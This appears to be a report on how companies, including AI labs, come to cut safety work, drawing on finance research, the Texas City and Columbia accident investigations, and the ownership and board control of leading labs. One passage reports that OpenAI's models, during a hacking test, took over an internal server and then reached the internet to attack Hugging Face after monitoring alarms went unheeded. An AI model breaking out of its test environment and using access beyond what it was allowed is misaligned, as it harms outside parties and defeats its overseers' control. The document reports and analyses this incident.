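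How a company divides money among its units is closer to the problem of dividing compute. *Evidence on the Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets*, by Ozbas and Scharfstein (2010), compares conglomerate units that were in a different line of business from the rest of their company with independent firms in the same industries. In industries with good prospects, as judged by firms' market value, the units invested less than the independent firms did. The gap was larger where top managers owned little of the company, which suggests that the managers' own interests contributed to it.

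A safety team, like these units, differs from the rest of its company, so this evidence suggests it might get too few resources even if its prospects were excellent. But Ozbas and Scharfstein used market values to judge which industries deserved investment, and an outsider can't apply that test to a lab because safety research has no market value. The comparison with independent firms also has a weakness, because a unit that ended up inside a conglomerate may have been a weaker business to begin with. Matching on size, age and profitability reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

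### Paying executives for social goals

If managers neglect safety because it doesn't affect their bonuses, an obvious remedy is to tie bonuses to it. In *Corporate governance and the rise of integrating corporate social responsibility criteria in executive compensation*, Flammer, Hong and Minor (2019) recorded which large US firms in the S&P 500 tied executives' pay to social or environmental goals from 2004 to 2013. After adopting such a scheme, firms reduced their emissions, produced more green inventions and started more social initiatives, and their market value rose.

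The rise in market value could help persuade owners. It suggests that the schemes directed managers' attention to things that were worth money in the long run but easy to overlook. However, because companies choose when to adopt a scheme, its effects are hard to isolate. A board newly concerned about pollution might introduce the bonus and order cleaner equipment in the same year, and the equipment would have reduced emissions without the bonus.

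Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022) are much more sceptical. For *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation*, they read the pay disclosures of the companies in the S&P 100. They argue that the environmental, social and governance (ESG) goals usually cover a few aspects of the welfare of a few groups, so managers may neglect whatever the goals leave out, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model predicts. They also found that in almost every case, outsiders couldn't tell from the disclosures whether the goals were demanding or just a way to pay the chief executive more.

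These studies contradict each other less than their titles suggest, because a scheme could work on average and still be easy to abuse. Flammer and colleagues measured average outcomes, several of which, such as emissions, people outside the company could check. Bebchuk and Tallarita examined whether the contracts gave anyone a reason to trust them.

For AI labs, the effect would depend largely on whether executives could fake meeting the goal. If a bonus depended on raising safety's share of R&D compute, executives could earn it by relabelling other work as safety work. A bonus for having no serious incidents would reward luck in most years, and might discourage staff from reporting problems. A bonus for specific tasks, such as finishing a set of tests that outside evaluators had chosen before training began, would be harder to fake, but it would leave out any danger the evaluators hadn't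 thought of.

### Independent risk officers in banks

Bank risk managers are a closer parallel to a lab's safety team, because their job is to stop profitable colleagues from taking dangerous risks. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, measured how much power these managers had at about 70 large US banking groups. Their index included whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was among its best-paid executives, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

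Banks that scored higher on the index before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, a lower risk of extreme losses, and better profits and share returns. From 1995 to 2010, banks with a high score in one year also tended to have a lower risk of extreme losses in the next. This is some of the best statistical evidence that the status of a safety function matters as well as its size, because a large risk department whose head nobody listens to would score badly on several parts of the index.

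It is hard to know how much the risk officers themselves achieved. A cautious board may both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans, in which case giving a reckless bank the same organisation chart would do little. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to control for this, but a bank's attitude to risk is hard to measure separately from the people it puts in charge. Most of the evidence about extreme losses also comes from a single crisis, and banks' performance in it might partly reflect whether they happened to have avoided mortgages.

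Outsiders can nevertheless use the index to find better questions to ask about AI labs than how many people work on safety. OpenAI's head of safety systems reports to an executive who is also responsible for research, which would probably lower the company's score for independence on a similar index. Direct access to the board's safety committee would raise it. It would also be useful to know how her pay compares with that of the people who launch products, although a private company has little reason to publish this.

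### What carries over to AI labs

These studies seem likely to apply in several respects to labs, where safety research pays off slowly, its results are hard to see, and moving its chips elsewhere looks like an ordinary business decision. Cohn and Wardlaw give similar reasons for expecting firms to cut workplace safety when money runs short. A shortage of chips could plausibly have the same effect as a shortage of money, but none of these studies tests this.

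The evidence about quarterly targets applies less well to AI labs that haven't listed their shares. They have no analysts' forecasts to meet, and their investors may care more about growth than earnings. This will change for labs that go public. The difference between private and listed companies may also be smaller than this suggests, since 86.4 percent of the private-company executives in Graham and colleagues' survey said they might cut discretionary spending to reach a target. That figure is rough because it comes from fewer than 50 executives.

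Vesting may matter at labs before they list, if executives can sell shares privately. In Edmans and colleagues' account, vesting matters because the holder expects to sell soon at a price that depends on what buyers can see. It would therefore make sense to look for cuts to safety work in the months before a large share sale and in the period after a listing when insiders first become free to sell.

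The settings in which Caskey and Ozel found weaker effects also suggest remedies for AI labs. Governments buy AI services and could refuse contracts to labs with poor safety records. Liability or insurance costs could discourage labs from neglecting safety, as workers' compensation costs do for factories, at least for harms small enough that a company could pay for them. Labs have no close equivalent to a union, though safety researchers who can easily get a job at a rival have some of the same bargaining power.

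The effect sizes shouldn't be applied to AI labs, because there are only a handful of leading labs and an average for thousands of manufacturers and shops is a poor guide to any one of them. An 11 percent cut, the size Edmans and colleagues found, would also be hard to detect at a single lab. Suppose a lab published its safety share every month, and the share was usually 6 percent but moved up or down by about a percentage point for ordinary reasons. The cut would lower it by less than 0.7 points, and an outsider would need about ten months of data from periods of pressure to distinguish that from chance. The shortage that Kahn's sources described at OpenAI was, on most readings of the pledge, many times larger and would have been obvious within a month or two.

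## Accident investigations in other industries

Studies of many firms can show that safety tends to suffer under financial pressure, but not which managers made which decisions. Accident investigators can sometimes establish this because they can demand internal documents and question the people who wrote them. Two of the most thorough such investigations examined the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City oil refinery and the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia. Texas City is the clearer example of diversion because investigators found written orders to cut costs and could trace the cuts to the unit that exploded. The cuts before the Columbia accident were larger, but it is harder to tell who was responsible for them or whether they caused the accident.

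### Texas City

On March 23, 2005, operators at the refinery were restarting a unit after maintenance. For over three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower without letting any out, while a faulty gauge showed the level falling. The tower overflowed into a disposal system that opened to the air, and the liquid formed a vapour cloud that an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 people, injured 180 and cost more than $1.5 billion. All the dead were contractors working in or near temporary offices, some of which BP had put within 121 feet of the disposal system.

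The fullest account is the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), for which investigators reviewed over 30,000 documents and conducted 370 interviews. Much of the report is about money. BP took over the refinery in 1999 by merging with Amoco, and BP's chief executive set a target for business units to cut their cash costs to at least 25 percent below 1998 levels by 2001. The head of refining told his executives that this was more a directive than a loose target. One refinery's leader refused to make the full cut, considering it unsafe after years of earlier cuts.

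The Texas City refinery cut its fixed costs by 23 percent in one year. Its capital spending on safe operation and on meeting health, safety and environmental laws fell by $33 million, or 45 percent, between 1998 and 1999. The training department that served the refinery and BP's neighbouring plants shrank from 28 people in 1998 to eight in 2004, and its budget fell from $2.8 million to $1.4 million.

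To connect these cuts to the explosion, investigators have to know what was missing that day and whether it would have made a difference. They can usually learn the first from the documents, but not the second.

| Resource | Decision on record | What was missing on the day | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | A 1999 plan to abolish the refinery's central training organisation | Operators had no training in the dangers of overfilling a tower | That a bigger department would have taught this |
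| Control room staff | Two operators' jobs merged into one in 1999, with later advice to add a second person for start-ups only partly followed | One operator ran three units during the start-up | That a second operator would have noticed the rising level |
| Repairs | Years of maintenance cuts, then a start-up despite known faults | A working level gauge, sight glass and pressure valve | That lack of money, more than lack of time or care, prevented the repairs |
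| Flare to burn off escaping vapour | A cheaper option chosen in 2002 | Any safe way to dispose of the overflow | Very little |

The missing flare has the strongest link to the accident. Dittrick (2007), in *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*, reports the investigators' view that a flare would have prevented the explosion or made it much less severe. Refusing to buy one was a serious failing by BP and Amoco, but it wasn't diversion, because the unit had never had a flare. The training cuts are a much better example of diversion because BP took away trainers the refinery already had, though the cuts' effect on the accident is less certain.

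BP disputed that budget cuts had hurt safety at the refinery. According to EHS Today's *CSB*, a spokesperson said the company's own investigation had not identified funding decisions as a root cause. BP had an obvious reason to deny the link after a fatal explosion, but the budget figures alone can't prove it.

### What BP's managers knew and what it paid them for

BP had a lot of evidence about the refinery's condition before the explosion. In 2002, a new site director thought its equipment was in complete decline and ordered a study, which BP shared with executives in London. The study warned of a possible major accident, citing more than 80 leaks of oil or gas in 2000 and 2001. A follow-up analysis that year concluded that the problems were "clearly linked to the reduction in maintenance spending over the last decade". In January 2005, consultants who had surveyed 1,080 employees reported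 an exceptional fear of catastrophe at the site.

In late 2004, BP's refining leaders asked for another 25 percent budget cut for 2005. The refinery's manager objected that this was too deep and got less than half of the cut restored. He was arguing for safety spending against his superiors in London, as Kahn's sources say the Superalignment team did at OpenAI. Investigators could read the manager's emails, whereas the OpenAI account relies on what those sources said.

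BP's bonus scheme probably made things worse. It gave cost-cutting a weight of 50 percent and safety 10 percent, and in 2003 and 2004 its only measure of safety was the recorded injury rate, a poor guide to process safety (the prevention of fires, explosions and chemical leaks). In 2003, BP dropped the completion rate for process safety tasks from its bonus calculation. That rate fell from 95 percent in 2002 to 79 percent in 2004, below the 90 percent target, while the refinery reported its lowest injury rate ever.

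This is close to what Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model predicts, because managers neglected a task once it no longer affected their pay. The evidence is only a before-and-after comparison at one refinery, where many other things were getting worse. But the refinery's process safety manager, who was in a good position to know, also said the fall began when the bonus formula changed.

A total safety budget could have hidden the neglect of process safety at BP. In 2004 the company greatly expanded a programme in which staff watched one another for unsafe behaviour. Staff recorded 48,000 observations that year, but the programme rarely covered process safety.

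A second investigation supports part of this account. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), chaired by former US secretary of state James Baker, concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for a sign that process safety was acceptable. It also found that operators and maintenance staff at Texas City had averaged 27 percent overtime over four years, which it regarded as a sign of understaffing. BP set up and paid for the panel, though *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt, Chairman and CEO, U.S. Chemical Safety Board* called its work independent and credible. The panel was not asked to examine what caused the explosion, so its findings can't confirm that the cuts did.

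### Texas City and the test of diversion

The Texas City case meets the first three parts of the test for diversion. Spending in 1998 provides a baseline, the refinery's accounts show the departure from it, and the chief executive's 1999 target is an identifiable decision. It is less clear where the money went. BP had a policy of limiting capital for refining, whose returns it considered volatile, so some of the money presumably went to other parts of the company.

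Counting only money, cutting the safety work for a one-off saving of $33 million would be worthwhile unless it raised the probability of a $1.5 billion accident by more than 2.2 percentage points. Nobody in 1999 could have estimated the probability that precisely, and the calculation is much too favourable to BP because it ignores 15 deaths. By late 2004 the case against further cuts was far stronger, because executives had seen studies linking the refinery's condition to earlier cuts.

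Some evidence is in BP's favour. Maintenance spending rose by 33 percent in 2003 and 2004, although much of the increase paid for repairs after breakdowns. According to an industry benchmark, Texas City spent more on maintenance than refineries of similar size and complexity. An executive in London seeing that figure could honestly have believed the site had enough money. But the same benchmark ranked the refinery 79th out of 82 in the country for the time its equipment was available to run, and it didn't measure process safety. An old refinery that its owners have neglected for a decade probably needs to spend more than its peers.

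### Columbia

About a minute after the space shuttle Columbia launched in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. When the shuttle returned on February 1, hot air entered the damaged wing and melted its structure, and all seven astronauts died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed NASA's organisation and culture as much as the foam.

John Logsdon told PBS's *Columbia Report Background* that NASA cut the shuttle programme's budget and workforce by 40 percent in the 1990s to pay for its other programmes. The Columbia accident board judged that this left too little margin for safe operation, and that NASA had handed too many safety responsibilities to contractors. Logsdon's description sounds a lot like diversion, but the 40 percent applied to the whole shuttle programme, including work with little bearing on safety, so it doesn't show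 how much was cut from safety work.

It is also unclear who made the decision. The Christian Science Monitor's *A harsh critique of NASA's culture* reports that analysts partly blamed Congress and the White House for underfunding the shuttle. NASA's managers chose how to divide a budget whose size they didn't set. If an AI lab's investors provided less money than it had asked for, its executives would likewise be responsible for the share that went to safety, but only partly for the amount.

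NASA was also under pressure to deliver a section of the International Space Station by February 19, 2004, and delays to earlier flights threatened that date. According to Government Executive's *Investigators say NASA culture partly to blame for shuttle explosion* (2003), investigators heard some parts of NASA deny that there was any schedule pressure while others complained loudly about it. Both groups could have been sincere, since a manager who sets a deadline may not feel the pressure it puts on engineers.

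The board's most useful finding for AI labs may be that NASA's safety staff lacked independence. They depended on the shuttle programme for their resources, although their job was to check its work, and they lacked the means to do detailed analyses of their own. Stephen Turcotte, a board member, said, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," according to a report by Warwick for Flightglobal. The board recommended an independent safety programme and a separate engineering authority that would control technical requirements and any exceptions to them.

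The link between the budget cuts and the Columbia accident is mostly inferred. Foam had come off on earlier flights without causing a disaster, and managers had grown used to it. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers did not obtain them. The pictures would probably have cost little, so schedule pressure, habit and a weak safety organisation explain this decision better than a shortage of money does. Still, a safety office with more staff and its own budget might have insisted on the pictures.

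Columbia therefore meets the test less fully than Texas City does. The baseline and the large cut from it are for the shuttle programme's budget, not for safety work. Several institutions shared the decision to cut, and nobody can say how much of the lost money would have gone to something that might have saved the crew.

### Hindsight and selection

Investigators study organisations that have had accidents, so they don't see the ones that cut safety spending and had no accident. Suppose 60 of 100 refineries cut their safety budgets, and over ten years three of the 60 explode, as does one of the other 40. Cutting has doubled the risk, from 2.5 to 5 percent, and investigators find cuts behind three of the four accidents. But if cutting made no difference and 5 percent of both groups exploded, investigators would still find cuts behind three of the five accidents. A handful of accident reports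 isn't enough to distinguish the two situations, and in both, 57 of the 60 refineries that cut their budgets had no explosion.

The Baker panel partly avoided this problem by examining all five of BP's US refineries. It found serious process safety problems at every one, which suggests that the problems at Texas City came from the company and not just from one badly run site. The other four refineries had similar problems without a disaster on the same scale, so the problems did not make one inevitable.

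Knowing about the accident also makes earlier warnings look more significant. Eight days before the explosion, a Texas City business plan warned that someone would probably be killed at the refinery in the next 12 to 18 months. Since 23 workers had died there in the previous 30 years, or about one every 16 months, this forecast was little more than an extrapolation of the site's past death rate. The safety manager's email that February is better evidence of foresight, because he wrote that the site was "on the verge of something bigger happening".

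The operators' mistake also looks more obvious in hindsight. In the previous five years, the level in the tower had risen beyond the range of its gauge in more than three quarters of start-ups without an explosion like this one, so an operator could reasonably have concluded that a high level was normal. Managers at an AI lab who cut a safety team and see no accident for a year might likewise wrongly conclude that the cut was safe.

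The best protection against hindsight bias is evidence recorded before the accident of what decision-makers knew and chose. BP's 2002 studies are good evidence of this kind because they were written before the 2005 accident.

### Investigations of AI labs

No outside body is known to have published a budget history of an AI lab. Investigators could say how many trainers BP's department had in two different years, but there is no reliable figure for how much compute OpenAI's Superalignment team had on any date.

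The closest thing to an accident investigation at a lab is the technical report OpenAI published in August 2026, after its models attacked Hugging Face in July. The report's table of contents has no section on budgets, staffing or safety compute, but the report gives a detailed timeline. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to a test of the models' hacking ability. The on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. On July 5, responders found that the models had taken over an internal software server, and OpenAI shut it down. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7, and the models began reaching the internet the next day.

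Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI acknowledged that, with hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response, and said it was still reviewing how it handles such incidents. Determining whether diversion contributed would require knowing how many people were on call in June, whether that number had fallen, whether they could stop a test on their own authority, and whether anyone was under pressure to meet a deadline. The delay could equally have been an honest misjudgment by a well-staffed team.

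Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis on the same day. OpenAI's announcement (2026) describes their work as an assessment of the models' behaviour. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between July 7 and July 13. That week doesn't include the June 27 decision or earlier decisions about staffing. By comparison, the Texas City investigators examined spending as far back as 1992, and BP did not set their remit.

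A Senate inquiry into OpenAI and a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into several labs opened that autumn. It isn't yet clear whether either will examine how the labs allocate staff and compute. Both bodies can demand documents, so they could in principle obtain OpenAI's quarterly compute budgets, which nobody outside the company has seen.

Such inquiries would be more useful if labs had to record their reasons for a cut when they made it. After Texas City, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) called on regulators to make refineries and chemical plants assess how reorganisations, staff reductions and budget cuts would affect safety. BP already had a process for reviewing staffing changes but didn't use it for the cuts at Texas City. If a lab had to write such an assessment before taking chips or people from safety work, an investigator could later compare what executives expected with what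 happened.

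## How labs are owned and controlled

Directors, shareholders or regulators could discover and reverse a cut to a lab's safety work before an accident prompts an investigation. To do so, they need information, power and a reason to care. Whether they have these depends largely on who owns the lab, who elects its board and what its leaders earn. The leading labs are unusual in these respects, even those that are now publicly traded.

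### The ordinary listed firm

In most large, publicly traded American companies, thousands of investors each own a small stake and none controls the company. They elect the directors, usually every year, and the directors appoint the chief executive and set his pay. The company publishes its accounts every quarter and its top executives' pay every year. If the managers do badly, the share price falls, and a rival or an investment fund may buy the company and replace them. The studies of earnings targets, vesting shares and workplace injuries mostly cover companies like this.

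These arrangements would do little to reveal whether resources were being diverted from safety work, because a company has to report what it spends on research but not how it divides the total between teams. A director could ask for the figures, but might not think to unless someone on a safety team complained. The most useful disclosure is probably executive pay, since outsiders can see whether any of it depends on safety.

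### Who votes at Anthropic

Anthropic's Class A shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The company sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, valuing it at about $1.1 trillion based on the shares outstanding, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The buyers got a claim on the company's profits but very little control over it. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes Anthropic's five classes of shares, of which only Class A was for sale.

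| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and staff | One per share, together 49.9% of ordinary votes | Yes |
| F | A company formed by seven founders | 50.1% of ordinary votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | On a few matters only | No |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon | None on ordinary matters | Yes |

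The founders' 50.1 percent of the vote comes from a single share, and issuing more Class A shares doesn't reduce it. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven founders can decide how to vote the share. If the founders can't agree, it follows the votes of the other shareholders. It has no expiry date but lapses once enough founders have left. Anthropic's lawyers added the share late. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares seven drafts of the S-1 and finds that the first had no founders' share and left control with the Trust.

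Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, to keep the board committed to developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The Trust elects four of the seven directors. *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (Wang, Kerber and Dastin, 2026) reports that founders and Class A shareholders elect the other three, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. With 50.1 percent of the vote, the founders can choose all three.

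The Trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. If he took chips away from safety researchers, the trustees would have to persuade their four directors to act, or replace any who refused. Those four are a majority of the board, so the trustees have real power over him, but using it would be slow and would depend on someone telling them about the chips.

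### Who can overrule the Trust

Anthropic's founders can overrule the Trust if employees support them, according to thezvi. Employees vote on this with Class E shares, and the number each employee holds depends almost entirely on how many ordinary shares they have pledged to charity.

In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the Trust's designers explained that a large enough majority of stockholders could change its terms without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would grow over time. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who has studied such arrangements, called this power a kill switch. He told Gioino, in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (2026), that trustees would avoid going too far because they would not want investors to throw them out.

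Trustees who want to protect safety work now have less to fear from investors and more from founders and staff. The employees with the most votes have given up a large part of their fortunes, so they are probably less likely than an investment fund to punish a trustee for delaying a profitable model. But the Trust is a weaker check on the founders. If they wanted to move compute from safety to capability research, and most of the staff agreed that the company had to keep up with OpenAI, the Trust might lose the argument even if the facts supported its position.

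The trustees may also lack relevant expertise. Kingston, a professor who teaches business ethics, worried in 2026 that the Trust's AI safety experts had left and that its remaining members knew more about foreign policy and economics than about losing control of AI. thezvi similarly sees the Trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. A former judge or central banker can recognise a broken promise, but would find it much harder to judge without advice whether an interpretability team needs another thousand chips, and many of the people best placed to advise them work for the chief executive.

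Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, which may be more likely than the Trust to notice a cut to safety teams' compute or staff. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Narasimhan also chairs the committee that sets executives' pay, Financial Express reports, so he could make some of that pay depend on finishing safety work. It is unclear whether the safety committee sees how much compute each team gets. If it doesn't, it could easily improve its oversight by asking for a quarterly table of those figures.

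### What Anthropic's leaders gain

Dario Amodei earned just under $18 million in 2025, mostly in shares and options, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options*. The average S&P 500 chief executive earned $22.8 million, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei made US$18 million in 2025*. His holdings matter much more than his pay. Anthropic's S-1 lists him with about 245 million Class A shares, including some options and some shares he may only have the right to vote. At the offer price they were worth about $20 billion, so a 1 percent rise in the share price would be worth about $200 million to him, or 11 times his 2025 pay.

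This gives him a strong interest in the share price, but it doesn't make safety work expensive for him. He holds slightly less than 2 percent of the company, so a safety programme that cost shareholders $1 billion would cost him about $18 million. The founders have also promised 80 percent of their equity to charity, so his own cost would be less than $4 million if he ignores the charities' loss. By Jensen and Meckling's logic, he could easily choose more safety work than his shareholders would, though he could also spend too much on any other project he liked.

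Anthropic's executives received new share awards in 2026 that depended on their staying at the company and on the listing going ahead. The conditions NDTV Profit describes include no measure of safety. Non-employee directors will get $100,000 a year in cash and $325,000 in shares, whereas the Trust's chair gets a fixed fee. The directors who would have to act for the Trust will probably receive about three quarters of their basic pay in shares, which gives them more reason than the trustees to worry about the share price.

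The dates on which insiders can sell could also matter. Most existing holders have to wait up to 180 days and the founders up to a year, with some exceptions. Under the terms The Legal 500 describes, employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings from the first day, and the founders can sell some shares after the results for the first quarter of 2027. If the link between vesting and investment cuts also holds at labs, the months before those results are a good time to look for a fall in safety compute.

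Anthropic's obligations to suppliers may create more pressure than its shareholders do. According to The Tech Portal, it has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. The amount due within 12 months is slightly more than a year's revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million. It can easily pay for now, since it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before the share sale. But if revenue stopped growing, the pressure to pay these bills could lead managers to move chips to paying customers, much as debt seems to affect safety at other companies.

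### OpenAI and its foundation

OpenAI's shares don't trade on an exchange. In June 2026, when Anthropic filed confidentially for a listing, Gioino expected OpenAI to list as well. OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, in a recapitalisation that left the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation with about 26 percent of the shares and Microsoft with about 27 percent. Employees and other investors owned the rest. Later fundraising has presumably reduced these percentages, but the Foundation still controls the company because it appoints every director.

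The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have opposed the recapitalisation, and they set conditions for letting it proceed. Delaware's attorney general described the main ones in a statement of no objection:

- On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can stop the release of a model even if the company's own rules would allow it.
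- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's, although he can attend the company's board meetings.
- The attorney general gets advance notice of significant changes to how OpenAI is governed.

On paper, these protections are stronger than Anthropic's. A director of an ordinary public benefit corporation has to balance safety against profit, whereas an OpenAI director has to ignore profit when deciding safety questions. But it isn't clear that dividing compute counts as a safety question. If OpenAI moved 500 chips from alignment research to ChatGPT, executives could call it a routine budget decision. The committee could respond by blocking the next model's release until the researchers had finished their tests. That would be a powerful threat, but it would not protect research on future systems that no current release depends on, which was the kind of work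 the Superalignment team did.

The committee also has to know about the cut. Gioino reports that nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board, so the people who supervise the company are mostly supervising themselves. Fried says that Altman picked OpenAI's current directors, and argues that they are no more constrained than their predecessors were in 2023. He doesn't expect them to do anything drastic soon, but thinks a structure that has to last for decades shouldn't depend on who is on the board today.

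In 2023, OpenAI's directors had full legal authority to fire Altman, but they could not keep him out after Microsoft, other investors and the staff pressed for his return. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* notes that the staff had a financial reason to want him back because they held valuable equity. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. A board that tried to protect safety work by removing a popular chief executive today would probably face the same threat from even richer employees. Ordering the chief executive to return some chips to the safety team would be much less likely to cause a revolt.

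OpenAI has let its staff sell shares even though the company is not publicly listed. In October 2025, the press reported one such sale of about $6.6 billion, which valued the company at $500 billion. Sales like this can create some of the pressure that listed companies face. But the buyers are professional investors who can ask for more information than the public gets, so it may be harder to hide a cut in safety resources from them.

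Altman's incentives are less clear than Amodei's. He received no equity in the 2025 recapitalisation, according to reports at the time, so he had no direct stake like Amodei's $20 billion. He could still benefit from OpenAI's growth, because he has invested in other companies, some of which do business with OpenAI, and because running one of the world's most valuable companies brings status and influence. Jensen's theory of empire building would fit him better than Stein's theory about share prices.

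Musk's lawsuit, which the advisory jury rejected on May 18, 2026, was the most prominent attempt by an outsider to hold OpenAI to its original mission. A worried customer or researcher has little hope of winning when a cofounder and early donor with almost unlimited money for lawyers could not. The attorneys general are therefore the most important outside enforcers, and they may come under pressure to relax their terms. Fried told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to list at a good price, he would not be surprised if the company asked them to change the agreement.

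### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other three large American developers are part of listed companies that founders control. These companies publish quarterly accounts, but an AI lab's safety team is far too small to show up in them.

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Its British subsidiary files its own accounts, but these cover only part of the lab and don't separate safety from other research. The lab's internal safety councils answer to the same executives who decide on its research. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind had sought more independence and spent years negotiating with Google for a separate legal structure, but failed to get one.

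Models of internal capital markets apply more directly to Google DeepMind than to Anthropic because DeepMind's leaders compete for resources inside Alphabet, which makes most of its money from advertising. Alphabet can afford to fund a lab through years of losses, but it can also quickly move the lab's chips to Search or its cloud business without anyone outside knowing. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has a strong interest in the share price. The Straits Times reports that he made $10.9 million in 2025, most of it for personal security, but $213.9 million under a measure that includes changes in the value of his unvested shares.

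At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has about 60 percent of the votes. In October 2026 the company announced that it would give shareholders new nonvoting shares, which would allow it to issue more stock while he kept control. A shareholder promptly sued, according to The Legal 500. Meta is a good example of outsiders noticing a safety problem and being unable to do much about it. Activist shareholders raised concerns about children's safety at its annual meetings for years, and Meta resisted them. Wang and colleagues report that in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns. Other shareholders may have voted against the activists on the merits, but even with their support the activists would have lost because Zuckerberg was opposed.

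xAI is part of SpaceX, which merged with it in February 2026 and listed its shares that June. The listing left Elon Musk in control of the company. SpaceX paid him only $54,080 in 2025, but has promised him extra shares with additional votes if its market value reaches $7.5 trillion and it settles one million people on Mars, according to The Straits Times. The value target is more than four times what SpaceX was worth at its offer price. The reported conditions don't mention AI safety, and an executive focused on them would have good reason to give chips to whatever raised revenue fastest. However, Musk is already the richest person in the world, and it is hard to know how much any pay plan affects what he does.

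| Lab | Who elects the board | Who could reverse a cut | What its leader stands to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trust elects four of seven, founders' votes decide three | The directors, under pressure from the Trust | Shares worth about $20 billion at the offer price, 80% promised to charity |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | The board, or the safety committee by blocking a release | Status and outside investments, no equity from the 2025 recapitalisation |
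| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's shareholders, mainly Page and Brin | Alphabet's executives and board | For Pichai, mostly growth in Alphabet's share price |
| Meta | Shareholders, mainly Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg | Growth in the value of his Meta shares |
| xAI | SpaceX's shareholders, mainly Musk | Musk | Extra shares for SpaceX's value and a Mars settlement |

### Founder control and pressure from investors

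Stein's model and the studies of earnings targets assume that managers fear how investors will react to disappointing results. Zuckerberg and Musk have much less to fear, because nobody can outvote them or buy their companies without their consent. Amodei is nearly as secure. Investors can't remove him, although the Trust's directors could. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on the day Anthropic listed, he promised it would "not bend to either business or political pressure". The founders' votes make this promise easier to keep.

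As Meta's controlling founder, Mark Zuckerberg can keep funding projects that investors oppose. The company's virtual reality division has lost more than $70 billion since the end of 2020, and many investors objected to the spending. A chief executive without that control might well have lost his job or closed the division. Shareholders would also be unable to stop Zuckerberg from spending that much on AI safety or from closing every safety team at Meta.

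A founder who controls the company still has a reason to make the next quarter look good, though a weaker one. In the survey by Graham and colleagues, executives cared about their own reputations as well as the share price, and a founder may care even more about the damage to their reputation when the company misses a forecast in public. Labs also pay researchers largely in shares, so if Anthropic's share price halved, a rival could more easily hire its best people, including its safety researchers.

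The findings on internal politics don't depend much on who owns the company. A vice-president at Anthropic or Meta still wants to reach his targets, and the founder can't see everything he does. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model could apply fully to managers even if the founder cares deeply about safety. For example, a founder might tell everyone that safety comes first but promote managers for shipping models on time, and never learn that one of them had borrowed the safety team's chips for three months.

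Founder control also makes it harder to call a cut to safety resources an agency problem. Musk, for example, is both the manager and the most powerful owner. If he moves chips from safety to a product, the decision may hurt smaller shareholders or the public, but better supervision by owners would not prevent it.

### Who can enforce a stated purpose

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, so Delaware law requires their directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. This requirement protects directors who want to spend money on safety. If Anthropic gave up $5 billion in revenue to test a model for another two months, shareholders who sued would have to explain why the directors could not weigh the public's safety against that money.

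The law does little to make directors spend on safety. It protects a decision that is informed, free of conflicts of interest and not so unreasonable that no sensible person would make it. A board that reviewed the figures and cut safety's share of compute from 6 to 3 percent would probably meet this standard, since it could argue that customers also benefit from better models. Directors must report to shareholders on the public benefit at least every two years, but the law doesn't specify what they must measure.

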